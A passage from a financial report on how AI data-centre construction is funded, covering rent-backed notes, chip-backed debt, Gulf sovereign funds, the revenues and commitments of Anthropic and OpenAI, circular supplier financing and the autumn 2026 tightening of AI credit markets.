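Aligned is using the money to build more data centres, refinance older debt and fill reserves. Such refinancing lets the industry grow faster, because construction lenders get their money back when a building is finished and can lend it again, while investors who dislike construction risk take over the financing. But if investors stopped buying the notes, construction lenders would have to extend their loans and would have less to lend for new projects.

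Aligned described the buyers of its notes only as institutions. Insurers, pension managers and bond funds usually buy such debt, so the final owners are mostly people with annuities, pensions and savings, few of whom will know that they have lent money to a data centre.

Nvidia wants to create a similar market for debt backed by chips. In August 2026 it announced memorandums with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for its customers (NVIDIA, 2026). At Bernstein's price, $500 billion would buy enough Rubin racks to fill about 19 GW of data centres. But the firms had not signed final agreements, so none of the money was firmly committed. The total may also overlap with other programmes, including Brookfield's $100 billion programme.

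*Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (Axios, 2026) reports that insurers, pension systems and sovereign funds would hold much of this debt, and that Nvidia might support up to 25 percent of the chips' residual value. The best argument for the plan is that older Nvidia chips have held enough value to serve as collateral. But Axios points out that deals like these assume no AI developer will find a way to do the same work with far fewer chips. If one did, chips everywhere would lose value at the same time. Spreading the debt among hundreds of investors would reduce each investor's loss but not the total.

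### Which risks each investor takes

| Investor | Construction | Tenant default | Re-letting | Value of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned's owners | Yes | Yes, before lenders | Yes, before lenders | Only indirectly |
| Lenders to Aligned's unfinished sites | Yes, in the last stages | Yes, after the owners | Little, unless repayment is late | Only indirectly |
| Holders of Aligned's rent-backed notes | Little | Yes, after the owners | Little, unless repayment is late | Only indirectly |
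| Blackstone's listed trust, in the Amazon portfolio | Little | Yes, but the tenant is Amazon | Yes, after 12 years | Only indirectly |
| Brookfield's AI fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Radiant |
| Buyers of debt backed by Nvidia's chips | Little | Yes | Yes, for the chips | Yes, perhaps with Nvidia's support |

The owner of a data centre building is exposed to falling chip values only indirectly, but the risk is not negligible, because a neocloud whose chips lose their value may stop paying rent. Aligned's owners are better protected than most because they have many tenants, but they are also exposed for the longest. The lenders plan to be repaid within about five years, before many of the leases end.

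### Sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund invests money that belongs to a state, often from oil or gas. It can hold investments longer than an ordinary infrastructure fund because no outside investor can demand a sale, although its own government can. It may also have aims besides profit. The Gulf states, for example, want access to AI chips, which need American export licences, and new industries to replace oil.

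Mubadala is an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with more than $300 billion invested in many industries. It established MGX to invest in AI, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). Mubadala also invests in AI outside MGX, and in October 2025 one of its units co-led a $1.38 billion equity investment in Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus.

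MGX gave commercial aims for the Aligned purchase. According to The National (2025), the buyers wanted to make Aligned a cornerstone of computing infrastructure for large AI workloads in North and Latin America. The deal gives Abu Dhabi no chips, since Aligned's tenants bring their own, but it could support the Emirates' case for export licences as well as earn a normal return. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on a plan for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own.

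The Kuwait Investment Authority joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) in 2025 as its first anchor investor from outside the founding group, according to the partnership's *MGX, BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners and Microsoft Welcome Kuwait Investment Authority*. Wren House, the Authority's infrastructure arm, hired Milbank to advise it on the completed Aligned purchase (Milbank, 2026), which suggests that Kuwait paid for part of it. Singapore's Temasek also joined the partnership. The participants have not announced how they divided the $21 billion, so outsiders cannot separate the states' share from that of BlackRock's other clients.

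In September 2025 the Qatar Investment Authority agreed to start a data centre business of more than $3 billion with Blue Owl, an American private credit and property manager. In December 2025 the authority's AI company, Qai, and the asset manager Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Both figures are for what the partners plan to build over several years, and the Qatari fund will supply only part of the money.

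**Saudi Arabia.** The Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 that plans to build about 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would cost around $76 billion. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Humain. Those would fill about 490 racks drawing roughly 70 MW, less than 4 percent of the planned capacity. Even if Saudi Arabia committed the full $76 billion, it could not spend most of it without further export licences.

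One test of motive is whether an investor with no national aims would have joined on the same terms. The Aligned deal passes because BlackRock's clients bought the company alongside MGX. Humain is harder to judge because its owner also wants to create a Saudi technology industry and might accept a low return to do so. Investors with such aims can keep funding construction after ordinary funds have stopped, but their money depends on oil income and relations with Washington, either of which could change for reasons unrelated to demand for AI.

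## The AI developers whose payments support the debt

Much of this money is safe only if two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, can pay for the computing they have ordered. Anthropic's payments support nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and buildings, and OpenAI will rent the Ohio campus for which Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion. Neither developer has an older business to help cover these payments, so both depend on revenue from their models and money from investors and lenders.

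Both are growing very fast, but only Anthropic comes close to covering its costs:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.8 billion |
| Revenue, Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, Q3 2026 | About +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of September) |

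The adjusted results leave out employees' pay in shares and, for Anthropic, charitable charges. The revenue figures are not quite comparable either. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer spends $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and OpenAI's records $80. Part of Anthropic's $7 billion lead is therefore money that its cloud partners keep and that it cannot use to pay rent.

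### Anthropic's two kinds of loss

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026, shortly before listing its shares. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

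Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, on computing of all kinds, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. It expects that share to fall as cheaper long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity, but competition is pushing its prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent.

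The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it did not come from running the business. Amazon holds convertible notes with a face value of $6.2 billion that it can exchange for a fixed 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. The notes become more valuable whenever Anthropic does. Anthropic must report them as a liability at their current value, which was $130.5 billion at the end of September, and record each increase as a loss. These charges came to $94.3 billion in nine months, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

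Each $10 increase in the value of a share adds about $18 billion to the loss, but Anthropic pays none of it in cash. The cost falls on the other shareholders, who will own less of the company once Amazon converts its notes, and not on landlords. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. At that price, the notes are worth about $22 billion more than at the end of September, so Anthropic may well report another very large loss for the fourth quarter even if business is good.

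### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion when it published those results. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives enough of the timing to set the payments beside revenue:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Yearly revenue at which they would take 58% |
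|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $122 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $202 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $52 billion |

The last column shows how much revenue Anthropic would need to keep its computing costs no higher, relative to revenue, than in the third quarter. Revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. To average $202 billion over the second period, it would have to grow by about 40 percent a year. The first year is harder, because revenue of $122 billion in the year to September 2027 requires growth of about 8 percent a month, enough to multiply revenue by about 2.5 within the year. Anthropic's revenue did, however, grow by nearly 14 percent a month in the third quarter.

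Anthropic could miss those targets and still pay, because it has raised so much money. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. It then raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Seven of its suppliers also agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. These sums total roughly $250 billion, though a little of that went to existing shareholders who sold in the offering.

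Anthropic's cash costs, excluding computing, are about $18 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If they stayed at that level, it could meet every commitment up to the end of 2030 with average revenue of about $65 billion a year, a fifth below the annual rate it had reached by October. That is reassuring for the investors in its five-year chip leases, but less so for anyone relying on rent in the 2030s, because Anthropic would reach 2031 with no savings and almost $450 billion still to pay. The estimate also assumes that banks would honour the credit line in a slump and that Anthropic makes no new commitments, which seems unlikely.

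Anthropic's revenue could fall by a fifth. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it comes from customers who pay for the text and data that the models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can leave in a week if a rival offers something better or cheaper, but some of Anthropic's own contracts are take-or-pay, which means it must pay even if it doesn't use what it agreed to buy.

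Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans its purchases around a bad scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it expects. Even if that percentile is accurate, there is about a one in ten chance of a worse outcome, and few people can forecast demand for a product whose sales grew twelvefold in a year.

About $213.8 billion of the earlier total was not firm, because it depended on conditions such as a partner obtaining finance or finishing a building, or because someone had a right to cancel first. Anthropic warned that if credit tightened, some of this capacity might arrive late, shrink or cost more. Lenders to these sites depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic needs the computing their loans fund to earn that revenue.

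Shareholders need far more growth than lenders do, so Anthropic could fall far short of its shareholders' expectations and still pay its rent. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, excluding employees' options and Amazon's remaining notes.

### OpenAI's losses and revised plans

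OpenAI is in a weaker position. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second, on the adjusted figures in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Its total loss still grew, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion while the costs implied by those figures rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of sales. Revenue would catch up with costs in about a year if each kept growing at its third-quarter percentage rate, but would never catch up if each kept growing by its third-quarter dollar amount.

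These figures don't measure cash use directly. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which uses no cash, so it is probably closer to OpenAI's cash use than the full loss is. Customer prepayments or delayed bills could make actual cash use higher or lower. If OpenAI used $10.9 billion a quarter, the $20 billion it has been trying to raise would last less than six months. It can also draw on a $122 billion round it closed in March 2026, although some of those investors pay in stages or only if certain conditions are met.

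OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish a schedule of commitments like Anthropic's. Its announced figures have also changed a good deal:

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing plans | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (November 2025) | About $600 billion by 2030 (February 2026) |
| Investment from Nvidia | Up to $100 billion, as OpenAI installed 10 GW (September 2025) | $30 billion (February 2026) |
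| Annualised revenue | About $70 billion (September 2026) | About $50 billion (October 2026) |
| Latest fundraising | $30 billion, valuing OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI's planned computing spending fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion partly because the newer figure covers five years, to 2030, instead of eight. The annual average fell less sharply, from $175 billion to $120 billion. For computing to take 58 percent of OpenAI's revenue, as it does at Anthropic, revenue would have to average about $207 billion a year over those five years. OpenAI's revenue in 2026 will probably be less than $50 billion.

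The revenue correction matters most to lenders. Landymore notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) that OpenAI gave the two figures only a month apart. A bank that had based the size of a loan on the first figure would have overestimated the borrower's income by 40 percent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also put off any stock market listing until 2027. It will therefore have to rely on private investors for longer.

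The case for OpenAI is stronger than its losses suggest. More than 100 million people pay for its products, its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, and it could cut spending on new models if it had to. But new models also revived its growth, and it has already signed long contracts for much of the computing.

### Suppliers that depend on the same customers

A few customers can make up most of a cloud company's backlog, so a large backlog is not necessarily evidence of wide demand. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog. Oracle announced a $455 billion backlog in September 2025, well over half of it reportedly from a single OpenAI contract worth about $300 billion over five years.

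Anthropic has spread its orders more widely. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of its commitments with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion over five years | 39% |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion over seven years | 39% |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 4.1% (of Alphabet's revenue) |
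| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, to June 2033 | 2.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 1.5% |

Anthropic's orders equal 63 percent of SpaceX's yearly revenue and about 23 times that of Nscale, a British neocloud. If Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon would lose an important customer, while Nscale would lose nearly all of its expected business. Nscale's lenders therefore depend, in effect, on Anthropic's ability to pay.

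Amazon has more to lose as an investor in Anthropic than as its supplier. It valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. That value is uncertain, since Amazon put the notes at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did on the same day.

Lenders cannot easily add up such exposures from company filings. Cape Fear Advisors found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides had named each other in their filings in only four of them.

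### How circular funding works

In circular funding, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer buys the supplier's products. The chip designer AMD and Anthropic provide an example that can be followed from start to finish:

1. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's chips (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026)). As part of the agreement, AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares.
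2. In August AMD borrowed $4.75 billion, its largest bond sale ever, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*, reported.
3. In November AMD agreed to pay $2.5 billion for Anthropic shares at the offering price, as the first part of its promise.
4. As AMD delivers chips, Anthropic pays for them, and AMD counts the payments as revenue.

AMD could have used the bond money for anything, so nobody can show that those dollars reached Anthropic. This makes little difference, because either way AMD pays out cash and later gets cash back as sales.

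The deal will supply real chips and computing, but it provides less evidence of demand than it seems to. AMD agreed to invest in Anthropic in the same contract in which Anthropic ordered AMD's chips, so neither commitment is an independent judgement of the other company. Treating them as separate signs of confidence counts the same evidence twice.

At the price Bernstein gives for Nvidia's racks, 2 GW would cost about $54 billion. AMD's $5 billion would cover less than a tenth of that, and Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere.

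Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If these notes cover the lease with $125.2 billion of rent, Anthropic could put off paying a third of it. Interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would become about $1.3 billion in three years. Broadcom's accounts could show a sale long before any outside customer had paid for it.

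Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic would find this money hardest to get when it needed it most.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC made the $26 billion share purchase in November. Each had promised a fixed sum at whatever price the public offering set (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*), so their purchases are weak evidence of what Anthropic is worth. The $81.3 billion from the public offering is better evidence, because most of those buyers have no chips or cloud services to sell to Anthropic. They paid more than the $70–78 a share that Anthropic first proposed, in a month when technology shares were falling.

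### Whether supplier finance is a problem

Defenders of these deals point out that supplier finance is common and has a long history. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows the customer's business better than a bank, and can find another use for the equipment if the customer fails. Besides making sales, Anthropic's suppliers own shares in the company that could become far more valuable.

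Supplier finance works when the customer can repay with money earned from someone other than the supplier. A driver who borrows from a carmaker, for example, repays the loan from wages earned elsewhere. In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent to young network companies that had few customers, and lost heavily when those companies failed. So the useful test for an AI developer is the share of its spending that outside customers pay for.

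In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing. Even if 43 percent of its revenue had come from its own suppliers and investors, the rest would have covered the computing bill. To cover all its adjusted costs, including staff, it would have needed about 88 percent of its revenue to come from other customers.

The true share of revenue from outside customers is probably high, although Anthropic's customer numbers do not prove it. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in a year, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. Those minimums add up to only about $5 billion, so a few very large customers could still supply most of the revenue. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds should count as outside revenue when another business uses and pays for the model, but not when the cloud company uses it for its own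 products. Some outside customers are young software companies that pay Anthropic with investors' money, and they might spend less if the boom ended.

OpenAI's revenue covers much less of its costs than Anthropic's does. In the third quarter, its $10 billion of revenue paid for about 48 percent of its adjusted costs. The rest had to come from its savings, investors and lenders. Its investors include Nvidia and Amazon, which also sell it chips and computing. If new investment stopped, Anthropic could keep paying its suppliers mostly out of sales, while OpenAI would have to halve its costs, double its revenue or use up its savings.

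## The credit tightening of autumn 2026

For most of the year to September 2026, lenders competed to fund data centres. In Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, recalled "unbridled enthusiasm" for lending to neoclouds and anyone else building data centres. During the autumn, many lenders demanded better terms and a few stopped making new loans, which put pressure on nearly all the funding channels at once.

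### September: discounts and a late power supply

In September, CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of high-yield bonds with 7.875 percent interest at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* presented the sale as a sign that lower-rated borrowers were in difficulty. A 1.5 percent discount adds almost 0.4 percentage points to the yearly return on a bond repaid after five years. CleanSpark also agreed to repay some of the principal in instalments so that it would have less to refinance at the end.

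The 1.5 percent discount was small, but one of the largest in a year. All four high-yield data centre bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 董 (2026), *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Investors wanted the extra return even though Meta can easily afford the rent, because the rent would not start until CleanSpark finished the building.

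Oracle gave lenders reason to worry about this in late September, when it sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl-owned developer of a huge site in New Mexico because the power supply was late. Such a clause excuses or postpones a company's obligations when something outside its control prevents the contract from going ahead. Banks had arranged $18 billion of debt for the project.

People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came. If they are right, this notice posed little risk to the loan's lenders, but it prompted other lenders to reread their own contracts. One hedge fund turned down a data centre deal after finding that a party could leave if the project was more than three months late, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 financiers. A lawyer described similar deals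 in which the computing customer could leave after a delay of 180 days.

Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, three banks that had led large data centre loans, became choosier about new ones. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found that investors in safer bonds were also wary of debt from highly rated AI companies, while they bid eagerly for debt from banks and industrial firms. Still, no borrower had yet been forced to withdraw a major deal.

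### October: CoreWeave's bonds fall

On Wednesday 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent and the yields on its bonds passed 15 percent. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no single trigger. High US inflation figures that morning had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.30 percent. Government yields fell back by the evening as investors looked for safety, but the prices of CoreWeave's bonds kept falling.

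The next day the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in October 2031 passed 16 percent, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), though EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reports that this was brief. The interest CoreWeave pays on those bonds is fixed, and the yield rose because their price fell. For example, a five-year bond paying 10 percent yields 16 percent if its price drops to about 80 cents on the dollar. Existing bondholders take that loss, and CoreWeave pays the higher rate only if it sells new bonds.

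Investors can also insure against a company's default by buying contracts called credit default swaps. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt now cost about $1 million a year. Reuters reported that this price implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier.

That percentage depends heavily on how much lenders would lose in a default. The price would imply a chance of about 63 percent if they lost half their money, but only about 46 percent if they lost four-fifths, as unsecured lenders to CoreWeave well might. Sellers of the insurance also want a profit for taking the risk, so the true chance is probably lower still. However, the price kept rising, reaching a record of about $1.3 million a year on 25 November, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026).

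Investors soon grew warier of other borrowers. The average high-yield data centre bond fell from about 101 cents on the dollar to about 95 (鲍 (2026), in *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave*). The neocloud Volta was trying to borrow $5 billion that week for a project in Norway with support from Anthropic (DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*). Its banks, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, had to offer lenders better terms until the loan yielded more than 11 percent, matching the highest rate so far for AI infrastructure. Later in the month, the cost of insuring against default reached record highs for Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta.

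Falling bond prices can put buyers off. John Yovanovic of MetLife's investment arm pointed out that a new bond may be a good long-term investment and still trade below its issue price within weeks. An investor who expects that has a reason to wait, and if enough investors wait, the issuer must offer a higher yield or abandon the sale.

Investors had become wary of new shares too. Firmus, an Australian data centre company backed by Nvidia, delayed its listing, and the planned or attempted offerings by Elice and Nscale also ran into trouble.

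### November: banks hesitate over guaranteed deals

On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in value. On 9 November Reuters reported that some banks were reluctant to finance further AI deals, even those backed by companies such as Anthropic and Google. The same banks had been eager to finance such deals a few weeks earlier.

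If that lasted, it would be the most serious event of the autumn, because so much of the funding for AI developers depends on guarantees. But the evidence is thin. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, two of whom said the change had come only in the previous few days, and it did not identify the banks. Lenders often pause after a bad week in the stock market. In October, Nebius dropped plans for a high-yield bond, then obtained a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup.

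In November, CoreWeave sought a loan backed by customer contracts, having ruled out new unsecured debt for its parent company. Dina reported that early talks pointed to a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent. That is about half the yield on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, a difference of about $300 million a year on $4 billion.

A better-documented case is QTS, Blackstone's data centre company, which cut a planned debt sale to private investors from about $800 million to about $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). This cut is also harder to blame on a weak borrower, and QTS's tenants were unlikely to be the problem. In July the rating agency KBRA (2026) had given a preliminary A+ rating to debt on 12 QTS data centres, all fully leased to investment-grade hyperscalers.

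Some investors thought the interest rate was too low, and others had already bought as much QTS debt as their limits allowed, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026). QTS might have raised the full amount at a much higher rate. Blackstone refused to pay it, because it borrows through many companies and investors would have demanded the higher rate from all of them. Even with strong tenants, QTS could not borrow the full amount at a rate Blackstone would accept.

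In August QTS had sold $3.9 billion of bonds for a site linked to Microsoft and attracted about $23 billion of orders. But 鲍 reported in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍* that QTS had to pay 7.228 percent, close to a junk bond's rate. Borrowing was therefore expensive before buyers became scarce.

### December: the high-yield market reopens

The market for new high-yield data centre bonds reopened on 7 December after being closed for about two months. The developer Applied Digital began selling $1.49 billion of bonds for a Louisiana site that it will lease to Meta (Newspim's *AI 데이터센터 업체들 하이일드 본드 시장 복귀* (2026), citing Bloomberg). The same day, TeraWulf launched a bond sale of about $5.25 billion for a Kentucky site that will supply Anthropic with 401 MW, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market briefing.

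TeraWulf is seeking terms that would be hard to get in a closed market. It planned to add only about $1 billion of its own equity, so bondholders would provide about five-sixths of the money. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will back Anthropic's rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. A successful sale would show that bond buyers, at least, still accept a strong company's guarantee, but the launch alone does not show this because the price and final size depend on the orders.

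CoreWeave's contract-backed loan is stronger evidence because investors had already ordered nearly twice the amount on offer. Just over a week earlier, the cost of insuring against a CoreWeave default had reached a record high. In October, news that CoreWeave was exploring investment-grade borrowing, including from insurers, had added to the selling because investors feared it would take on much more debt.

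### What caused it

Higher **government bond yields** raised borrowing costs for everyone. The Bank of England attributes the rise in yields to energy prices after the conflict in the Middle East, higher expected policy rates and concern about government debt. The average yield on investment-grade technology bonds reached about 6 percent in late October, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers' spreads, the extra yield they pay over government bonds, had widened by about 0.5 points since the start of the year. Together, these figures suggest that government yields account for nearly two-thirds of the increase, but the estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods and bonds.

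Rising government bond yields explain only a small part of the rise in CoreWeave's bond yields. One of its bonds yielded 9.675 percent when issued and 15 percent in October, an increase of more than five percentage points. If government bonds contributed about one point, more than four came from doubts about CoreWeave or companies like it.

**The volume of debt.** By mid-October, US issuers had sold $106 billion of bonds to finance individual projects, many of them data centres, compared with $37 billion in all of 2025. MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), reprinted from Forbes, counted $37 billion of junk bonds for US data centres alone by late October, more than four times the previous year's total. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026.

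Lenders limit how much they put into one industry, even if they think every loan is sound and have no doubts about AI. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centres grew from 8 to 12 percent of commercial property lending in three years. Some insurers that cover banks against loan losses had told the broker Willis Towers Watson months earlier that they were at or near their limits. QTS's sale shows that bond buyers have the same problem.

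The first two causes also reinforce each other. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in September that large bond sales by technology companies were one reason government bond yields had risen.

**Construction and power delays** mattered most for unfinished sites, and they explain why CleanSpark had to pay extra despite having Meta as its tenant. They also made exit clauses more dangerous. If a customer can leave after a six-month delay and the grid connection is a year late, lenders could lose their main source of repayment.

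Reuters linked the Democrats' victory in Congress to fears of more oversight of data centres, and analysts at the investment bank Baird warned that delays or bans on construction could hurt Oracle and CoreWeave. The election cannot explain much of the October fall, which came three weeks earlier. The later stock market slump came in the same week as the election, so it is unclear which unsettled the banks more.

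OpenAI corrected its annualised revenue during the same weeks, which gave lenders a concrete reason to doubt AI revenue. Yet customers did not visibly cut their orders. CoreWeave's backlog grew by over a quarter between June and September, and Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had first proposed. Most of these customers have signed contracts for several years, so a fall in demand would take time to appear in such figures.

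Government bond yields and the volume of debt seem to have done the most to raise borrowing costs for strong borrowers. For weak borrowers, construction delays and the risk of having to refinance at very high rates probably mattered more.

### Who could still borrow

| Borrower | What happened |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and other large technology companies | Kept selling bonds, at wider spreads |
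| Anthropic | Raised $81.3 billion from new shares in November |
| CoreWeave, against a Meta contract | Borrowed $4.3 billion in December at 3 points over SOFR |
| CleanSpark, for a Meta site | Borrowed $2.3 billion at 7.875 percent, with a discount |
| Volta, for an Anthropic-backed project | Borrowed $5 billion at more than 11 percent |
| QTS | Raised about $300 million instead of $800 million |
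| Nebius | Dropped a high-yield bond and took a secured bank loan |
| CoreWeave's parent company | Gave up selling unsecured debt at current yields |
| Elice, Firmus and Nscale | Suffered setbacks to their share offerings |

Large, profitable companies could still borrow throughout the tightening. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that corporate bond sales had broken their pandemic-era record by late October. An extra half a percentage point of spread on $30 billion of new bonds costs $150 million a year, less than 0.5% of Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter alone.

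Data centre owners with good tenants had to pay more to borrow. The best-rated securities backed by data centre rent yielded less than 5 percent at the start of 2026 and nearly 7 percent by October. The data centre owners have often fixed the rent for many years, so they cannot pass the cost on to tenants. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said such securities become much harder to issue when the yield approaches 8 percent.

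The borrowers that came closest to losing access to the market were trying to sell debt that was not backed by a particular tenant or asset. CoreWeave and Nebius both turned to secured loans instead. These loans help them keep building but give the new lenders first claim on their best contracts and equipment, which leaves less for unsecured lenders if the borrower fails.

### How one default would spread

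None of these borrowers defaulted, so the autumn revealed more about the price of credit than about whether the guarantees would hold. The invented data centre from the start of this report shows how a default would affect lenders and investors. If Pell AI stopped paying two years after the site opened, Tern Equipment, the SPV that owns the racks, would still owe $1.6 billion, which a chipmaker has guaranteed. Marsh Lane would owe life insurers $1 billion on the building, and pension funds provided its $300 million of equity.

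1. **The cloud company fails.** Corvid Cloud loses $1.1 billion a year of income and cannot pay rent to Tern or Marsh Lane.
2. **The guarantor pays.** The racks sell for only $700 million because other tenants are also giving up capacity. The chipmaker covers the other $900 million, and Tern's lenders lose nothing.
3. **The insurers take a loss.** The empty building sells for $800 million, so the insurers lose $200 million. Even before the sale, a downgrade to junk would have forced them to hold more capital against the debt.
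4. **The pension funds lose their stake.** They owned the equity in the building, so their $300 million is gone.
5. **A bank is stuck with a temporary loan.** It had lent $500 million for a second building next door, expecting Marsh Lane to repay it within a year by selling bonds. Nobody wants those bonds now. The bank may eventually recover everything, but until then it cannot lend that money to anyone else.

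The guarantor, insurers and pension funds lose $1.4 billion between them, which large institutions can usually absorb. The bank may lose nothing, but its loan is the reason developers that have never dealt with Pell AI now find it harder to borrow.

Something like the last step was already happening in October, without a default. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was near its limit for the industry, and that selling a loan or passing on its risk could take five months. Ad Valorem reports that Applied Digital's December bonds are meant partly to repay a temporary loan the company took out on 20 November. The lenders behind that loan were therefore also counting on the bond market to reopen.

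A chipmaker that had guaranteed many such sites could face several claims at once. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, expects the difficulty to shift from finding strong guarantors to finding investors willing to take more risk on the same few guarantors.

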